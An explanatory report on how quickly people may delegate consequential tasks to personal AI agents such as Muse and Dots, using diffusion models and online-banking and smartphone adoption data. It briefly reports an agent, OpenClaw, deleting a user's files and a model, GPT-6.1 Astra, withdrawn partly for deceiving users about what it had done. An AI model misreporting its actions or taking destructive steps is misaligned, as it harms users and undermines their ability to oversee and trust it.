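# How fast people will hand consequential tasks to personal AI agents, and whether their trust will match the agents' reliability

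## What does it mean to delegate a task to a personal AI agent, and what would a forecast have to predict?

A personal AI agent is a computer program that acts for one person. It works through accounts the person has connected, such as an email inbox, a calendar or a payment card, and it can send a message or book a flight itself. Delegating a task means having the agent carry it out instead of doing it oneself. Meta released an agent called Muse to consumers on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI released one called Dots on 29 September. People already delegate small errands to agents. It is much less clear how quickly they will delegate tasks that can harm their finances, health, legal standing or reputation, and whether their trust will match how well the agents perform.

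### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions and finds information, and the person does the rest. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to show how an agent differs. A chatbot helps word a reply, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out what the person would want to say and send the reply. Both can run on the same model. OpenAI's agent, Dots, launched on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also uses for the "Pro" reasoning option in its ordinary chatbot. The agent also has access to accounts and permission to use them.

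Meta's AI agent Muse runs on its own isolated computer in the cloud, which also stores the person's data and passwords. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* lists the kinds of apps users can connect: email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home controls.

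A Dot also has its own cloud computer and works towards a goal between conversations. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes setting up a Dot that had no access to other tools at first and asked for each one when a task required it. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) lists some of the office work a Dot did for the journalist Casey Newton. The Dot turned down a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped to fill in an insurance broker's form after finding the lease and searching city websites.

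Connecting an account can give an agent very different powers. With email, a Muse user chooses whether the agent may only read messages or also send them. Bank connections allow less. ChatGPT's finance feature can see balances, transactions, investments and debts but, according to Android Authority, cannot change anything in the accounts. Before Muse's launch, Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, likewise reported that it would track expenses on users' bank accounts, a much smaller power than moving money. Purchases go through a separate channel. Muse pays with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates single-use card numbers. OpenAI added a wallet to Dots on 13 November, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the person reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then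 authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

### Four levels of delegation

How much authority a person hands over can vary a great deal within one task. Suppose an internet provider promised a household $60 a month for two years, then charged $85 from the thirteenth month. The household notices after three such bills. It has overpaid by $75, and it wants that money and the old price back. (The case is invented, though Meta gives lowering a bill as an example of what Muse can do.)

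At the first level, *advise*, the agent reads the bill and the original offer and explains that the promise still holds. The person makes the phone call. If the agent has misread the offer, the result is an awkward conversation.

At the second, *prepare*, the agent finds the old confirmation email, adds up the overcharge and writes the complaint, but leaves it as a draft for the person to send to the provider.

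At the third, *act after approval*, the agent opens the provider's chat window, argues the case and comes back with an offer. The provider will credit the $75 and charge $65 a month in return for a new 24-month contract with a $200 cancellation fee. The agent then waits for the person to agree, a pause called an approval step.

At the fourth, *act without approval*, the person has told the agent to sort out the bill, and the agent accepts the offer. The person learns about the contract from the activity log, from the next bill, or when they move house in the spring and have to pay the $200.

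The third level protects people only as well as the approval screen informs them. A screen that offers "$65 a month" and leaves out the 24 months is little better than no screen. People also stop reading the screens. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives said that asking for approval of every small action can lead users to approve by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Someone who authorises in advance any settlement below $70 a month has moved to the fourth level for that dispute, perhaps without realising it.

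It is also sometimes unclear whether a program or a person is doing the task. Human contractors placed some of the calls that people made through Muse, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). A customer who believes that a program is arguing with their internet provider may instead have a human contractor making the call.

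The settings that companies offer do not line up neatly with the four levels. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four options:

- "Always ask" requires consent even before the program reads anything in a connected app.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires consent for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets minor changes through, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
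- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. The standard account-wide menu does not include it, though some individual apps do.

A person on "Allow low-risk actions" is at the fourth level for tidying a calendar and at the third for sending an invitation. Because the level depends on the task, it makes very little sense to assign a single level to a person. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, similarly gives an earlier OpenAI product three grades of autonomy in *ChatGPT Agent*, because the agent sometimes hands control back, sometimes asks for feedback and sometimes carries on when no feedback comes.

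The ladder records who executes a task and who holds final authority, but not how far person and agent collaborate or who leads. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that delegation combines all four as separate things, so one could object that a single ladder is too crude. They surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible tasks, and respondents often wanted the agent to do most of the work while a human made the final decision. Leaving out collaboration and leadership is probably acceptable for forecasting, since a company's logs can show whether a person approved a payment, while the answer to who led depends on whom one asks.

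### Which tasks are consequential

A task is consequential if a plausible mistake would do the person more harm than they could easily ignore, or would be hard to put right. This depends on the size of the loss, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether other people see the mistake. Visibility matters because a client or an employer will remember what they read even after an apology.

Real failures differ widely in these respects. AARP recalls that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The incident became well known mainly because it was funny. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. The table compares both failures with three other possible errors.

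| Error by the agent | Size of loss | Reversible? | Visible to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpays for eggs | At most $31 | Perhaps, with a refund | No |
| Deletes files | Possibly years of work | Only from a backup | No |
| Declines an invitation the person wanted | Hard to price | Sometimes | Yes |
| Accepts a 24-month internet contract | $200 to leave | For a fee | Only to the provider |
| Changes the timing of blood-pressure medicine | Possibly serious illness | Not reliably | Usually not |

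Of these errors, only the one with the eggs was clearly inconsequential. A bad result on any one of the three properties can make an error consequential, as the deleted files show. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned of a similar range of harms. In a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East, she said agents could damage a reputation, leak medical information or empty a bank account.

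Tasks can also become consequential partway through. The internet dispute began with $75 at stake and ended in a contract worth $1,560 over two years, so a person who assessed the risk at the start would have misjudged it.

The money threshold has to depend on the person, because $200 is a minor loss for some households but a week's food for others. A survey could set it at a day's pay. Company figures on "risky" actions are a poor substitute for such a survey. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending any comment and editing any file, so counting them would greatly overstate how much consequential work people delegate.

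### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often, and how consistently, an agent does what its user wanted without causing harm. Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do the task properly. Reliance is whether the person actually delegates the task and whether they check the result.

How much people trust an agent often differs from how much they rely on it. A tired parent may let an agent deal with the internet provider while expecting it to do a mediocre job. Another person may be sure that an agent would write a good birthday message and still prefer to write it themselves. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation of that task. Trust in an agent's ability also differs from trust in the company that runs it. Someone can think Muse is excellent at booking flights and dislike the idea of Meta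 holding their email.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability on each type of task. Over-trust is trust above that reliability, and under-trust is trust below it. An average across tasks can hide both. Suppose a user expects an agent to succeed in 95% of grocery orders, 90% of bill disputes and 50% of flight changes, when the true rates are 95%, 60% and 85%. Her average expectation of 78% is close to the true average of 80%. But she is 30 points too confident about disputes, so she may end up with a bad contract, and 35 points too doubtful about flights, so she keeps changing them herself.

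Users also learn about an agent partly from its own reports, which can be false. OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. An agent like that would raise people's trust while giving them worse service.

### What "adoption" can mean

Adoption is the share of a population that has started using something, but "using" an agent can mean at least five things. Suppose a survey of 100 adults finds that 40 have tried an agent at least once, 20 have set one up with a connected account, 8 use one every week, 3 have let one spend money with their approval, and 1 has let one spend money without it. A journalist could truthfully report adoption as either 40% or 1%.

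Whether people move from one of these groups to the next depends on the companies as well as the users. At first, Dots were available only on expensive plans and not in most of Europe. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to $20-a-month subscribers and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI restricts spending more tightly. Its wallet requires a scan for every purchase, so nobody can let a Dot spend through it without approval, however much they trust it. A single product decision could quickly change that. Meta has a commercial reason to make buying easy, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions.

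Default settings can shift the figures too. In September OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had chosen to let it use their connected data without asking each time. It then made new health connections follow each user's general setting, which allows this unless the user changes it. Any later figure will therefore also include people who never made that choice. The permission covers only the use of data within ChatGPT, so emailing a training plan to a running partner, for example, still requires consent.

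### Two questions with checkable answers

The first question, about behaviour, is what share of a given group will be delegating a given kind of task at each level by a given date. For example, in December 2028, what share of Americans aged 65 or over will have had an agent complete a consequential payment in the previous 30 days without approving it themselves? If the forecaster assigns each person the highest level they reached for that kind of task, and adds a category for those who delegated nothing, the shares sum to 100% and researchers can check them with a survey. The forecaster also needs to state the population, because if 10% of adults use agents and 30% of those users let them spend money, the share is 30% of users but 3% of adults.

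The second question is how far people's estimates of an agent's success rate will lie from its measured success rate on the same tasks. If people expect a rate B and tests find a rate R, the gap is B − R, which is positive for over-trust and negative for under-trust. Both rates are hard to measure, even before one chooses among the formal measures of calibration. Partial success is one difficulty. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* saved $35, which a generous scorer could count as a success, though the reviewer clearly did not. Users and testers have to apply the same standard, and a harmful failure has to count for more than a harmless one.

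The agents also change while people are using them. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra in September. In November OpenAI began routing some of their tasks to a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and then released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An opinion someone formed of their Dot in October may therefore be about a system that no longer does the work, so B and R have to be measured over the same weeks as well as on the same tasks.

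## How do new technologies spread, and can the curve be forecast early?

By early December 2026, consumers had been able to use Muse and Dots for less than three months, so a forecast for December 2028 has to extrapolate from a very short record. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have studied diffusion, the spread of an innovation through a population over time, for more than 70 years. They can describe an adoption curve very well once it is complete, but they are bad at predicting its course while adoption is still under way.

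### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is a cross between genetically unlike corn plants, and American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to its use in each state and in smaller crop-reporting districts:

share at time t = K / (1 + exp[−(a + bt)])

K is the ceiling, b is the slope (how fast the share climbs) and a sets the origin, the date when planting gets going. AcaWiki's summary of the work, *Hybrid corn*, reports R-squared values of 0.98 or higher, so the curves accounted for nearly all of the variation in the data.

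Many of the differences in origin came from the suppliers. A hybrid that suited Iowa did not necessarily suit Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones. Seed companies also entered some areas years after others, and farmers in the late areas often had no hybrid to buy. Profit mattered too. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), also by Griliches, attributes regional differences in use to how much farmers gained from switching. The rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had earlier stressed farmers' contact with one another. Both accounts can be true, since a farmer may well learn about the profit from a neighbour.

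Low agent use in a country may reflect late availability rather than reluctance, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing countries. Most Europeans could not get a Dot before 2 December, so low use in Europe in November was not evidence of caution.

### Rogers's adopter categories

Everett Rogers, a sociologist, drew many such studies together in the book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters, followed by the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%). These percentages come from dividing a bell curve at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date. Rogers defined adoption strictly, as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available" (quoted by EBSCO), so someone who tried an agent only once would not count as an adopter.

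These categories describe people after the fact, which is a serious weakness in a forecast. Innovators are by definition the first to adopt, so predicting that they will adopt agents first is circular. The percentages are also shares of everyone who eventually adopts, so nobody can identify the first 2.5% until adoption has finished.

Defenders of the categories can reply that traits measured beforehand, such as income, education or a record of buying new gadgets, help predict who adopts early. That claim is testable, but the traits have to carry over from one product to the next. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, describe a proposal by Goldenberg and Oreg that laggards with one generation of a product often become the first buyers of a later one. Somebody who kept a cassette Walkman and never bought a CD player might have gone straight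 to an MP3 player. Similarly, a person who never got used to their bank's app might be happy to tell an agent to pay the gas bill. Traits can therefore still be useful for prediction, provided someone checks them against data on agents, but this does little to support the categories.

### Scoring personal agents on Rogers's five attributes

Rogers also proposed that how people perceive five attributes of an innovation affects how fast they adopt it. The table gives rough judgements of personal agents on each attribute, scored from 1 (slows adoption) to 5 (speeds it). The errand is a grocery order, and the consequential task is the dispute with the internet provider, where the agent can accept a new contract without approval. The definitions of the attributes follow TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* and the Open University.

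| Attribute | Meaning | Errand | Consequential task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what it replaces | 3 | 2 |
| Compatibility | Fits people's values, habits and needs | 4 | 2 |
| Complexity (5 = simple) | Hard to understand or use | 4 | 2 |
| Trialability | People can try it on a small scale | 5 | 2 |
| Observability | Other people can see the results | 2 | 1 |

Relative advantage depends heavily on reliability. Suppose the agent saves its user 45 minutes on the phone, worth $15 to her at $20 an hour. If there is a 10% chance that it accepts a contract that costs $200 to leave, the expected loss is $20, and she is better off making the call herself. An ordinary software update could cut that chance to 5%, which would lower the expected loss to $10 and make delegating worth $5 to her.

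Agents are fairly compatible with people's habits, because users keep their email and cards and can message Muse in WhatsApp. They are less compatible with people's wish to make the final decision themselves, which was common in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues.

Asking an agent to do something is simple, often simpler than using the website it will visit, but understanding what it is allowed to do is harder. For example, a user who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" has to guess which actions the company considers low-risk.

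Errands and consequential tasks differ most in trialability. A farmer could plant hybrid seed in one field and compare the harvest, and a shopper can let an agent buy one week's groceries. The user with the internet dispute could start by having the agent write drafts, but she would learn little from twenty good ones about whether it would turn down a 24-month contract. Many consequential tasks, such as buying a house, are also too rare for most people to experiment with.

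Other people can't easily see the results of an agent's work. A neighbour could see a field of hybrid corn from the road, but an email from an agent looks like any other email. Failures are more visible, as the story of the $31 eggs shows, so people may hear about many more failures than successes.

The scores suggest that people will delegate grocery shopping well before contracts. They don't indicate when either will happen, because Rogers gave no formula for converting attributes into a rate of adoption.

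### The Bass model

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass (1969) gave an equation for when people first buy a new product. He assumed that the timing depends on how many others have already bought it. Bass tested the equation on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well.

Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) the rate at which that share is growing. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so, and the model sets it to

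f(t) / [1 − F(t)] = p + qF(t)

The rate p is how fast people would adopt regardless of others, for example because of advertising. The rate q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 per year, the remaining eventual adopters adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half have adopted.

Since f is the derivative of F, the equation becomes dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F). Separating the variables and splitting the fraction gives

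[q / (p + qF) + 1 / (1 − F)] dF = (p + q) dt

Integrating from F = 0 at t = 0 gives

(p + qF) / [p(1 − F)] = exp[(p + q)t]

and solving for F gives

F(t) = {1 − exp[−(p + q)t]} / {1 + (q/p) exp[−(p + q)t]}

Multiplying F by the ceiling, m, turns it into a number of people or a share of the whole population.

Adoption is fastest when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest, which happens at F = (q − p)/2q. At that point the left-hand side of the integrated equation equals q/p, so the peak comes at

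t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

This holds only if q is greater than p. Otherwise adoption is fastest at launch and then declines. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

Forecasters often take typical values from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which covers 213 applications from 15 articles. *The Diffusion of Services* (Libai, Muller and Peres, 2009) gives the meta-analysis's averages as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, the rate of adoption peaks after 6.2 years, and half of the eventual adopters have joined after about 6.6 years and 90% after 11.8.

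Those dates are probably too early for a typical product, at least counting from its launch. With the average values, the model predicts that a product will reach 1.7% of its market potential in about six months. Peres and colleagues describe a study by Golder and Tellis of 31 successful US product categories. Those introduced after the Second World War took six years on average to reach takeoff, the point where sales suddenly accelerate. Average penetration at takeoff was 1.7% of market potential. In *Innovation Diffusion*, Muller and Peres attribute the mismatch to the model's assumption that everyone is in contact with everyone else and starts influencing them immediately.

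Other averages give later peaks. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on published research, lists p = 0.001 and q = 0.51 for developed countries, which would put the peak at 12.2 years, though the notes also list the time to peak sales in those countries as 16 years. Agents could spread faster, since they need no factory or shop. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and a later peak, and that including this gap improved early forecasts. This is hard to apply to agents because nobody can say exactly when their development began.

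An S-curve can fit adoption data well even if people did not copy each other. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution (many modest incomes and a few very large ones) and the price keeps falling, people who never talk to each other can produce an S-curve by buying when they can afford to. A cheaper subscription will bring in people held back by price, but people waiting to see how their friends get on may ignore the discount.

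### Why early forecasts fail

In an invented example, surveys find that 2% of adults have delegated a consequential task by the end of the first year and 5% by the end of the second. One forecaster thinks that 30% of adults will ever do so, and another thinks 80%. Each can choose p and q to match both surveys exactly. The first gets p = 0.052 and q = 0.535, the second gets p = 0.020 and q = 0.450, and none of these values looks unusual.

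| End of year | Share of adults, ceiling 30% | Share of adults, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 23.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 51.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 65.9% |

Any other ceiling above 5% would fit the two surveys equally well. A third survey would hardly help, because the two forecasts differ by only 0.3 percentage points in that year, and a poll of 1,000 adults has a margin of error of almost two points. A single poll of that size could not reliably tell the forecasts apart until about the fifth year. By then, adoption is already slowing in the first forecast, while its fastest growth is still more than a year away in the second.

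Errors in the early surveys make the forecast even less reliable. If the second survey had found 6% instead of 5%, a difference well within sampling error, the forecaster who assumed an 80% ceiling would have predicted 40% for year five instead of 23%.

A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling from the data, together with p and q. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, tested this by generating artificial data from a Bass curve with known parameters and fitting the model to the early part by nonlinear least squares, the usual method. In conditions like those of real marketing data, the fit could underestimate both the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. So if 50% of people were eventually going to adopt, the forecast might be 40%.

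The same thing seems to happen with real products. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted, as if growth were about to stop. Across twelve innovations, when observed adoption rose 10%, the estimated ceiling rose roughly 5%, q fell 10% and p rose 15%. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute this to ill-conditioning, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of quantities being estimated. They consider the errors large enough to make long-term predictions from such models problematic.

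Raising every early estimate of the ceiling would not reliably correct for this, because the error can also go the other way. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used simulations and twelve real data sets, and found that the direction depends on the shape of the curve. When the curve has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, early estimates of the ceiling are too high and fall as more data arrive. A forecaster with two years of data does not yet know which shape the curve will have.

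Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to estimate only p and q from the adoption data and to set the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions. This is sensible, but a forecast based on such a survey depends on whether people do what they say they will. Sultan and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts from the averages of past products and revises them as new data come in. That should stop a single odd survey from producing an absurd p or q. It helps less with the ceiling, because the share of people who ended up with a colour television is a poor guide to the share who will let a program sign contracts.

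### What the model leaves out

The Bass model counts first purchases, so nobody in it ever leaves. That is a reasonable simplification for refrigerators, but people can easily try an agent for a month and give up. Libai and colleagues added a departure rate, δ, and allowed people who leave to come back later. If N is the current number of users, then

dN/dt = p(m − N) + q(1 − δ)(N/m)(m − N) − δN

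Use then levels off below the ceiling m, when as many people leave as join. With the average p and q and 10% of users leaving each year, it settles at 74% of the ceiling. With 30% leaving, it settles at 24%, even though everyone in the target population is still a potential user. Retention can therefore matter more than any plausible difference in how fast people first try an agent.

In real data, ignoring departures made the estimated ceiling too low by 18% for US mobile phones, 22% for online banking and 48% for cable television. The cable figure is the least certain because the model fitted that series poorly. The lower estimate is still the right one for forecasting how many people will be using the service if the departure rate is expected to stay the same. But if the product improves, fewer people will leave and some former users will return, as some disappointed customers of early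 online banking did.

Agents routinely improve after release. OpenAI changed the models behind Dots within two months of launch. Several researchers who studied successive generations of products, such as mobile phones, found or assumed that p and q stay the same from one generation to the next while the potential market grows. Stremersch, Muller and Peres examined 12 product categories and found that later generations took off sooner, apparently because time had passed and not because they were later generations. These studies cover distinct products that people choose to buy, whereas an agent can improve overnight without its user choosing anything. It is unclear how a model of generations should treat such improvements.

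Bundling causes a different problem. The model treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision that does not depend on other products, but Meta can offer Muse to people who already use WhatsApp, and OpenAI extended Dots to people who were already paying $20 a month. Suppose an update offers an agent to 100 million people, and 8 million try it in the first week and 1 million in the second. A Bass curve fitted to those two weeks would have a huge p, almost no q and a ceiling just above 9 million, even though people who wait to hear from a friend might adopt months later. The generalized Bass model, which multiplies the hazard by a factor for price and advertising, could account for the initial push, but only if forecasters knew how big its effect would be. In studies that Muller and Peres review, it fitted the data about as well as the original.

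Sales of some products fall after an early peak and later rise above it, a pattern that marketing researchers call a saddle. This can happen because of a recession, or because enthusiasts and ordinary buyers rarely talk to each other. A forecaster who looked at agent use during a saddle would probably conclude that use had reached its ceiling.

The ceiling can also move. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) compared an ordinary logistic curve with a version that allowed for a flexible ceiling, changing technology and people abandoning the technology. The second version fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better. Nobody has enough data to fit a similar model for agents. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to their models of six innovations, the estimates drifted more as new observations came in. With only two or three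 surveys, it is better to keep the simple model and report results for several ceilings.

A company can also move the ceiling with a single decision. If OpenAI stopped requiring a scan for each wallet purchase, the ceiling on unapproved purchases by Dots would jump from zero, and a curve fitted to earlier purchases could not predict how far.

Many forecasters work around the shortage of data by borrowing p and q from an older product that seems similar. Lilien and colleagues warn that this biases forecasts towards success, because the past data come mostly from products that succeeded. If a borrowed curve shows 40% of adults using agents in some future year, but there is a 30% chance that agents flop and use stays at 2%, the expected share is about 29%. Forecasters have to judge the chance of a flop for themselves, since researchers know little about how failed products sold.

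## What do online banking and smartphones show about speed and gaps between groups?

A forecaster could estimate how fast people will adopt AI agents from the adoption of online banking or smartphones. Online banking also required users to trust a computer with their money, and many people will use their agents through a smartphone. Online banking took about 12 years to go from 10% to 50% of American adults, and smartphones probably took five or six. In both cases the oldest adults were about ten years behind the youngest.

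### Online banking in the United States

Some Americans banked from home before most had heard of the internet. *Online Banking 2006* (Fox and Beier, 2006) describes a 1994 survey of the people who paid their households' bills. In that survey, 9% sometimes used a computer or telephone to pay bills or move money, and 13% did a year later. Pew, a US research organisation, later began asking internet users whether they banked online.

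| Date | Share of internet users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 17% | about 7% |
| September 2002 | 32% | about 17% |
| November 2004 | 44% | 25% |
| December 2005 | 43% | about 29% |
| September 2007 | 53% | 39% |
| 2010 | 58% | 46% |
| Spring 2013 | 61% | 51% |

The first two rows come from Pew Research Center, the third from Fox (2005), *Online banking jumps 47% in two years*, and the fourth from Fox and Beier. The 2007 figures come from HispanicAd, and the last two rows from Fox (2013), *51% of U.S. Adults Bank Online*. The shares marked "about" are Pew's user counts divided by the adult population, roughly 209 million in 2000 and 220 million in 2005. Linear interpolation between the surveys puts online banking at 10% of adults near the end of 2000 and 50% in late 2012.

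Growth in online banking among internet users seemed to stop in 2005. Fox and Beier mention one explanation from industry analysts, a "trust gap" between people used to making financial transactions online and people who were not. The pause may also partly be sampling error, because the 2004 survey reached only 537 internet users. The share banking online rose above 44% within two years, so that level was not a ceiling.

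In November 2004, 60% of internet users aged 28 to 39 had banked online, against 38% of those aged 18 to 27 and 25% of those over 60. People in their thirties probably had more bills to pay than younger adults. By 2013 the youngest adults were ahead, with 66% of those under 30 banking online compared with 26% of those aged 65 or over. About half of that 40-point gap came from lower internet access among the older group, only 56% of whom were online. Among internet users, the gap was 20 points (67% against 47%), according to The Financial Brand.

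Income and education mattered among internet users too.

| Internet users who had banked online | 2002 | 2004 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 21% | 32% | 48% |
| Household income $75,000 or more | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| High school graduates | 27% | 42% | 47% |
| College graduates | 37% | 52% | 75% |

In 2013, poorer internet users banked online at roughly the rate richer ones had in early 2004. High school graduates were also about nine years behind college graduates. The gap widened from 14 to 27 percentage points by income and from 10 to 28 by education. Some of this may be because people with less schooling who first went online in 2010 were probably less keen on the internet than those who had done so in 2000.

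### Mobile banking

*Consumers and Mobile Financial Services 2016* (Dodini, Lopez-Fernandini and colleagues) reports annual surveys by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Among people with a mobile phone and a bank account, the share who had used mobile banking in the previous year rose from 22% in the 2011 survey to 43% in the 2015 survey.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, asks households a stricter question about how they mainly access their account. Among households with an account, 5.5% mainly used mobile banking in 2013 and 48.3% did in 2023. The share passed 10% around the end of 2015, so it took roughly eight years to grow from 10% to almost half.

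Much of this growth came between 2017 and 2019, when the mobile share rose from 15.1% to 34.0% and the share who mainly banked on a computer fell from 37.0% to 22.8%. Most of the new mobile bankers had probably banked online for years and just changed devices. This is encouraging for companies that sell agents to people who already use chatbots, but the comparison is limited because moving from a laptop to a phone changes little about how someone makes a payment.

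| Age of householder | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 19.7% | 35.3% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| 35–44 | 8.6% | 22.0% | 49.8% | 66.4% |
| 55–64 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 39.7% |
| 65 or over | 0.6% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 19.3% |

Whether the age gap narrowed or grew depends on the measure. The youngest households were 33 times as likely as the oldest to bank mainly by phone in 2013, and four times as likely in 2023. But the difference in percentage points tripled, from 19 to 57. The lag in years is easier to interpret. It was about ten years, since the oldest households in 2023 were almost exactly as likely to bank mainly by phone as the youngest had been in 2013.

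Nearly all mobile bankers aged 65 or over in 2023 had started after 55. Everyone in that age group had been at least 55 in 2013, when hardly anyone of that age banked mainly by phone. So the older group did not catch up merely because younger mobile bankers grew old.

In the Federal Reserve's 2015 survey, use of mobile banking varied much more with age than with income or education. It was 67% among people aged 18 to 29 and 18% among those aged 60 or over. It was 45% in households with at least $40,000 a year and 38% in poorer ones, and 47% among people who had been to college and 35% among the rest. Some groups that banks had served badly were more likely to use it. Dodini and colleagues found that, among phone owners with bank accounts, 55% of those who also turned to services such as payday loans or check cashing used mobile banking, compared with 39% of those who relied on their bank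 alone.

### Smartphones

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35% of US adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, 51% in January 2013, 77% in November 2016 and 85% in early 2021. The share has been 91% in every survey since 2024. Pew changed from telephone interviews to web and postal forms between 2021 and 2023, which may account for some of the growth after 2021.

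The series starts too late to include the 10% mark. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 91%, drawn through the 2011 and 2013 figures, reaches 10% in 2007, so the rise from 10% to 50% would have taken between five and six years. This estimate is rough because it assumes that growth before 2011 followed the same curve.

Smartphones had a head start over online banking. In May 2011, 83% of adults already owned a cellphone of some kind, so many of them could switch to a smartphone when their old phone broke.

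Older Americans were slow to adopt smartphones. Ownership among those over 65 rose from 11% to 13% in the year to early 2012, according to eWeek's *Pew*. By then it had already reached 60% among college graduates and people with household incomes of $75,000 or more. *New Survey Data From Pew Research* (Price, 2017) reports that ownership among the over-65s later rose from 18% in 2013 to 42%. It was 61% by 2021 and 79% by 2026.

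Pew Research Center found that smartphone ownership in 2012 was 53 points higher among adults under 30 than among those aged 65 or over, which puts the younger group at about 66%. The older group probably passed that level ten years later, in 2022. The gap had shrunk to 35 points by 2021 and 18 by 2026, mainly because almost every young adult already had a smartphone. Differences by income and education are now about as large. In households with less than $30,000, 80% of adults own a smartphone, compared with 98% in those with $100,000 or more. Ownership is 84% among people who did not go beyond high school and 96% among college graduates.

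### Comparing the speeds and the lags

| Technology and measure | From 10% to 50% | Oldest group behind youngest |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, all adults | about 12 years | 9–10 years, at 26% |
| Mobile banking as main method, households with accounts | about 8 years | 10 years, at about 19% |
| Smartphone ownership, all adults | 5–6 years (estimate) | about 10 years, at 66% |

The lag for online banking depends on the assumption that about four in five adults under 30 were online in 2003. If so, about 26% of all adults under 30 were banking online by late 2003, and people aged 65 or over reached that level in 2013.

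The lag is about ten years in every row, even though the speeds differ so much. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because mobile banking needs a phone, usually a smartphone, so older people who were slow to buy one were unlikely to take up mobile banking quickly. All the figures also come from one country in one period. Ten years is a sensible starting guess for the lag with agents, but it could easily be six.

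### Differences between countries

The share of people using online banking in the European Union rose from 25% in 2007 to 51% a decade later, according to Euronews (2018). The same rise took eight and a half years in the United States.

Differences within Europe are far larger. DBnomics' *Individuals using the internet for internet banking* reproduces yearly figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for people aged 16 to 74.

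| Country | 2013 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 82% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Czechia | 41% | 68% | 73% | 84% |
| Germany | 47% | 61% | 50% | 67% |
| Cyprus | 23% | 41% | 65% | 81% |
| Bulgaria | 5% | 9% | 15% | 31% |

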